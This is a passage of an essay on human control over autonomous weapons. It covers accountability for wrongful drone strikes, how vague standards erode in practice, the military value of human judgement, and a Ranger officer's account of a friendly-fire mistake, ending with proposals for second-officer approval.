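Accountability at launch may also mean very little after a mistake. A commander who relied on properly tested software and set sensible limits has probably committed no crime, even if the drones hit ten buses. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for rules that reach beyond individual intent, since existing law is built around human decisions. The law has always tolerated honest mistakes, and a commander who ignores a known error rate is reckless, so existing law is adequate for a single release. It is less satisfactory if an army releases drones every day, expects ten wrongful attacks each time, and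 can find nobody at fault for any of them. Responsibility would then have to fall on the state and on the officials who approved the software.

Ingvild Bode, who wrote the air defence study with Watts, doubts that any written standard will hold if practice goes against it. *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, which she wrote with Hendrik Huelss for E-International Relations, applies the argument about precedent to AI weapons more widely. They ask whether an operator could meaningfully supervise a system like Russia's S-400, which can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage more than 36 at once.

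Their argument applies especially to an undefined word like "appropriate". If crews come to spend three seconds on each target and nobody objects, three seconds may become the appropriate level, and the rule will still seem intact. Negotiators can also change the wording. In March 2026 the United States proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will. A commander can act in good faith without knowing what the drones will hit.

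Horowitz's side can fairly reply that a breach of a rule doesn't automatically become the new rule. Practice can also become stricter, as it did when the US Air Force took firing authority away from Patriot crews in 2003. But people noticed the Patriot failures because the missiles killed allied airmen. Wrongful attacks on strangers behind enemy lines are less likely to prompt a correction. Bode and Huelss are therefore most persuasive about standards that contain no numbers. A limit of 30 minutes or five square kilometres is harder to weaken unnoticed, since anyone with the records can see whether a unit exceeded it.

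Part of this debate is about whether a machine "decides" anything. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics misuse the word when they apply it to autonomous weapons. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to Heller, argues that such weapons still deserve scrutiny because they transform the role of the people who used to decide. This second framing is more useful because a commander who approves 200 attacks at once has a different job from an operator who approves one, whatever the software is doing.

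### What armies gain from human judgement

Armies themselves benefit from keeping people involved. Software that recognises the shape of a tank may also accept a burnt-out wreck or an inflatable decoy. If 40 per cent of the tank-shaped objects in an area are fakes or wrecks, 80 of 200 drones will be wasted on them. An operator who spots three-quarters of them saves 60 drones for real targets. At $1,000 each, those drones cost only $60,000, which is a small sum for a mass producer, but the saving matters to a side with few drones because it has 60 more to use without building any.

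Avoiding friendly losses poses a similar problem. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72 tank, so a classifier trained to find T-72s can't tell from a tank's shape which side it belongs to. A map of friendly positions helps, but troops move, and a drone with no radio link has only the map it was given at launch.

There is less evidence on escalation. Bode and Huelss mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly doubted a warning system that reported an American nuclear attack. He had some minutes, and he knew that a real attack would probably involve more than a handful of missiles. A drone operator with six seconds and one video image has neither advantage. A commander may prevent more escalation by keeping conventional drones away from borders and neutral ships than an operator could by checking each target.

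Human judgement can also go badly wrong in good conditions. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a decision he made in August 2009 while leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

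Ramos concludes that taking people out of lethal decisions would be a mistake. He thinks AI that combined sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but that it should inform the decision, not make it. In his view, close combat on the ground depends on context and intent that software can't handle. For example, a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb.

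Ramos's experience supports only part of that. It shows that a trained officer with good equipment can make a serious mistake when all his information points the same way. An autonomous weapon with the same inputs might well have fired too. It is also an example of accountability, because Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his. One engagement can't show how often officers are right, or whether a machine would be wrong more often. To find that out, an army would have to give people and software the same recorded scenes and compare their mistakes.

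The case is more useful as a warning about second checks. The snipers and the machine-gunners agreed, but they were in the same tired patrol and expected the same enemy, so the second report may have added less than it seemed to. The Cove suggests that a unit require a second officer's approval for AI-recommended strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm, and set a maximum delay in the procedure. Given Ramos's mistake, the second officer should probably be someone who has other information and has not already heard the first answer.

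Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work where there is little to confuse them, such as at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace. An army with fifty operators and a thousand drones could therefore release drones against warships under mission-level approval and keep its operators for roads and towns, where a second look is most likely to change the decision.
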